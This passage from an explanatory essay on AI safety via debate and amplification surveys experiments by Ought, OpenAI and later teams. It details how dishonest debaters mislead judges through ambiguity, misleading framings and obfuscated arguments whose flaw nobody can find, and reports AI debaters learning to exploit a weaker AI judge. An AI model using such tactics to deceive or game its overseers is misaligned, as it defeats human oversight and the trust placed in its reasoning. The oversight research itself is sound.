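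Ought continued to pursue factored cognition when it turned to Elicit. Ought (2022) described splitting long tasks into short, independently meaningful ones as "the fundamental problem to solve" in building AI systems that people supervise by checking their reasoning rather than their results. In the August discussion, Ought illustrated this with the question of whether a medical study was double-blind. Part of that question is whether the participants were blinded, which depends partly on whether there was a placebo. The system can find the paragraphs that relate to placebos and check each one for a statement that a placebo was used.

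This is a much easier case than the film reviews. Scientific papers usually state such things outright, and a system that can search the whole paper is less likely to overlook missing evidence than a judge who sees only a few quotes that someone else picked. No one in this example is trying to mislead the system either, so its success would be weak evidence that narrow checks can withstand a dishonest expert. Elicit later became an independent company, according to Ought's *Updates*, which also list a software library and a tutorial for factored cognition with language models.

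Experiments on debate also left it unclear whether the mechanism or the test was at fault. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who had not read a text became no more accurate when they saw arguments for two rival answers. Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, reported that adding counterarguments did not help either. In a later comment, Stuhlmüller wondered how much these results were intrinsic to supervision by people who see only a little, rather than due to incidental choices about how those people interacted with the models.

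## What the results meant for debate and amplification

In amplification, a person combines answers to subquestions without seeing how copies of the AI reached them. Ought's judges did almost the same thing when they assessed the root claim while taking four subclaims as given, so their mistakes are directly relevant to that part of the proposal. The mistakes are less directly relevant to debate, because a debate judge usually reads everything that both sides say. But nobody can read all of a very long argument, so some versions of debate narrow the dispute each round until one small claim decides the winner. A judge who rules on that claim after seeing little of the argument can make the same kinds of mistakes.

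The film-review study did not test whether the honest side in a debate can lead the judge to the flawed step. Ought collected judgments on every step of every tree, so nobody had to know where the flaw was. Judging every step is feasible with five steps but not with a million, so in a debate about an argument that large, the honest side has to direct the judge to the flaw. A team at OpenAI was finding at about the same time that this can be hard.

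### OpenAI's debates about physics

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how the OpenAI team had people debate questions in front of human judges in the second half of 2019. The work overlapped with Ought's. Erol Akbaba, who had devised one of the strategies in Ought's game, also took part in OpenAI's debates, and the team tried a task in which the debaters had a text and the judge saw only a few quotes. The team settled instead on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because they involve concepts that confuse the judge. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

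One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team's target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. It set the target that high because it wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. In the early debates, where both sides wrote freely, even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably pick the right answer.

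Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. They also split the problem up in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. In a made-up example about the ice cube, a debater argues that the bubble takes up space below the waterline and the air escapes when the ice melts, so the water level falls. Both premises are true, so an honest debater who attacks only the premises will lose. The conclusion is false because the level depends on the weight of the ice, not the size of the bubble. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that much water, so the level stays the same.

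The first fix was to narrow the debate. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four claims and objected to the other's. The next round was about a single disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This is much like Ought's Most Interesting Branch, except that the judge could look back at earlier rounds for context.

Narrowing made ambiguity a bigger problem, because each debater had only 250 characters to make an argument. An example adapted from Barnes and colleagues shows how a dishonest debater can exploit the ambiguity. The debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10 (there are four), because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5 itself, the second count is correct, but the argument counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong. The debater can wait for the objection and then choose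 whichever meaning avoids it.

The second repair, cross-examination, was meant to stop this. The honest debater may question copies of the opponent from the moment when the opponent made the claim, with no knowledge of what happened afterward. If the copies stick to one meaning, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that fails under it, and if they contradict each other, the honest debater shows this to the judge. AI systems are easy to copy. For human debaters, the team proposed questioning a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that point. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples. Judges in Ought's experiments could not ask anyone to clarify an ambiguous word, such as whether "kids" meant teenagers.

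In a follow-up, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) also describe a remedy for misleading frames. The honest debater could make the next round about whether the claims so far favor the opponent's answer. In Ought's trees, a judge already had to answer that question, and the judges of the argument about the banned film still missed the gap. But unlike Ought's rebutters, an honest debater can explain in words what is wrong.

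Some judges were also inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano began admitting only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition kept out people who knew too much physics to need the debate.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

One dishonest tactic still worked after all these repairs. Beth Barnes came across an early form of it while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued from Bernoulli's principle (faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure) that one pipe squirts farther. When she argued the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where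 the mistake was.

This is an obfuscated argument: a long argument for a false conclusion whose few flawed steps neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater uses a test that can show that a number has factors without finding them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater argues that there are no factors:

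1. If there were any, one would lie below the square root of RSA-2048, so it is enough to rule out that range.
2. The dishonest debater picks a number X in the range, so that the factor seems equally likely to lie on either side, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it.
3. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. Someone who could always tell would find the factor after about a thousand such choices.
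4. The honest debater therefore has to guess. If the guess is right, the dishonest debater splits the remaining range in the same way.
5. If the guess is wrong, the disputed claim is true, and so is everything the dishonest debater needs to say in its defense.

The chance of guessing right at every step is about 1 in 2^1000. Barnes and Christiano leave out the limit at the square root. Without it, the honest debater can choose correctly the first time, because one factor lies below the root and the other above it. The later choices are just as hard.

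The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, saying that some step in the proof of the test must be wrong but it is unclear which. A judge who checks a few steps will find no errors in the honest argument and almost certainly none in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard in a way that checking the proof is not. They were more worried about ordinary subjects, where the two kinds of argument look alike.

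Their recipe for such subjects starts with a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should help your case a lot if the judge accepts it. You then argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it, and defend both claims the same way.

In formal logic we can count the errors. Let F be a false claim and A any statement with a 50% chance of being true. The argument for F has two parts, "A" and "if A, then F." If A is true, the second part is false. If A is false, the first part is false and the second is true. So exactly one part is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. We can split each part in two again in a similar way, and a true part always splits into two true ones. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 parts, only one of which is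 false, so any one part is 99.9% likely to be true.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments, so this part of the evidence is mostly their own experience with a small set of puzzles.

When false claims got past Ought's judges, the judge was looking at the flawed step but lacked the context to see what was wrong with it. Anyone who had read the review could have explained the flaw. Obfuscated arguments pose a different problem, because nobody knows which step to show the judge, even though the judge might recognize the flaw immediately. Ought's most promising remedy, rebuttals in the form of claims, doesn't help with such arguments because it relies on a rebutter who knows what is wrong.

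Judging every step, as Ought did, works if the argument is short enough to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano point out that debate is then unnecessary, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through all the steps. But the checker would have to be extremely accurate. Two of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments had about 30 claims each, even with less than half of the tree written out. On the smallest claims, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Ought's judges disagreed far too much to make such fine distinctions.

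### What obfuscation means for the two proposals

The original hope for debate was that a judge could trust an enormous argument after following one path through it. The mathematical results behind this hope assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They cover PSPACE, a class that includes problems whose full solutions are exponentially long, and cross-examination extends them to the larger class NEXP. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, we can trust only conclusions in MA, which roughly means that the whole argument is short enough to write down and check. An argument that stays correct despite a few errors would also be safe. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind, and that obfuscation "might be an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate."

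Amplification can go wrong in this way without anyone lying. According to a reply in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting up a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. The overseer can't always tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without unpacking all of it. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, agreed in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021) that the problem affects both debate and amplification. He was unsure whether it would matter in practice, and thought that methods for making AI systems robust should be able to address it.

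Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) gave a more specific reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Under their rules, the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the problem into subproblems, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each claimed answer. Suppose the prover makes 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Under the earlier rules, that ignorance would protect the argument. Here, the estimator can put each claim at 99%. Those small doubts add up to one expected error, which is enough to undermine the conclusion, and the prover can't show that any particular estimate is off without knowing where the error is.

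Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as the opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. This condition is close to Barnes and Christiano's exception for arguments that survive a few errors, so fragile arguments remain a problem. The proof also assumes the judge will answer the final, smallest question correctly, and the film-review study gives reason to doubt that people will.

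### How much small trials can show

AI safety researchers disagree about what to conclude when small groups of people do badly on tasks divided among them. Optimists about amplification point to its scale. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 2 to the power of 100 workers, or roughly a million trillion trillion. A few dozen people with a few minutes each are a poor model of that. Developers who find a good way to split up tasks can also teach it to every copy of an AI at once, whereas human participants must each learn it separately.

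Skeptics reply that companies have been testing for centuries how well work can be divided among people. Ten engineers can design something that none of them could design alone, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of the whole. If they were replaced by 100 people who each had a tenth of the time, the project would probably fail. Large bureaucracies don't seem to work better than small ones either. Even if many problems can be split up, one essential subproblem that can't be split is enough to spoil the result.

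How well the comparison with companies holds depends on why companies struggle. If they struggle because employees compete for credit and promotion, copies of a single AI with a single goal might do much better. But even people who share a goal have trouble finding out what their colleagues know, or how much work a request would create for them.

The film-review study can't settle whether large trees work, because its own trees were far too small. It gives the skeptics some support, since Ought's judges had no reason to compete with each other and still went wrong for lack of information. A larger tree could supply more context, but somebody would have to decide which context each judge needs. Nobody has shown that large trees fail, but amplification depends on them working, so its supporters still need evidence that they do.

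### Later experiments with whole debates

The main experiments on debate since then have let judges read the whole exchange, so they provide little evidence about judging single steps. Two of them hid a text from the judge, as Ought had. In the 2022 experiments on reading comprehension, short written arguments did not help judges. But according to Carro and colleagues, who review this work, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped judges more than hearing from a single advocate did. The difference suggests that seeing the whole exchange is not enough to help judges, and that its form matters too.

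In their own 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues asked human judges to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose to 57.6%, which is encouraging because about half of them started with a false belief about the technology, and judges who heard from only one advocate did not improve. But guessing would have been right half the time, and the result is far below OpenAI's target of 90%.

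Confidence was more informative in this experiment than in Ought's. People who had read a debate answered correctly 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. When Ought required the median judge to be 75% confident, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if people can better tell how much they know after hearing both sides in full.

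AI judges, like Ought's participants, tend to believe what they read. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges read debates about whether a proposed answer was correct. In 14 of 20 conditions, at least 70% of their errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. In one condition with 982 cases, the judge accepted a wrong answer 13.5% of the time and rejected a right one 3.4% of the time. To counter this tendency, Kenton and colleagues instructed the judge in one of their setups to ignore persuasive language and reject any mathematical solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, since the debater might have invented the result.

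Training makes this weakness more serious, because a debater rewarded for winning will learn which errors the judge tends to make. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. People have exploitable habits too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical tactics give one side an advantage with human judges when the correct answer is known, and argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it.

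Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed in theory that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested the idea with panels of seven AI judges who discussed each debate after reading it. In panels of different models, the discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, and judges in the minority gave up correct answers about twice as often as wrong ones.
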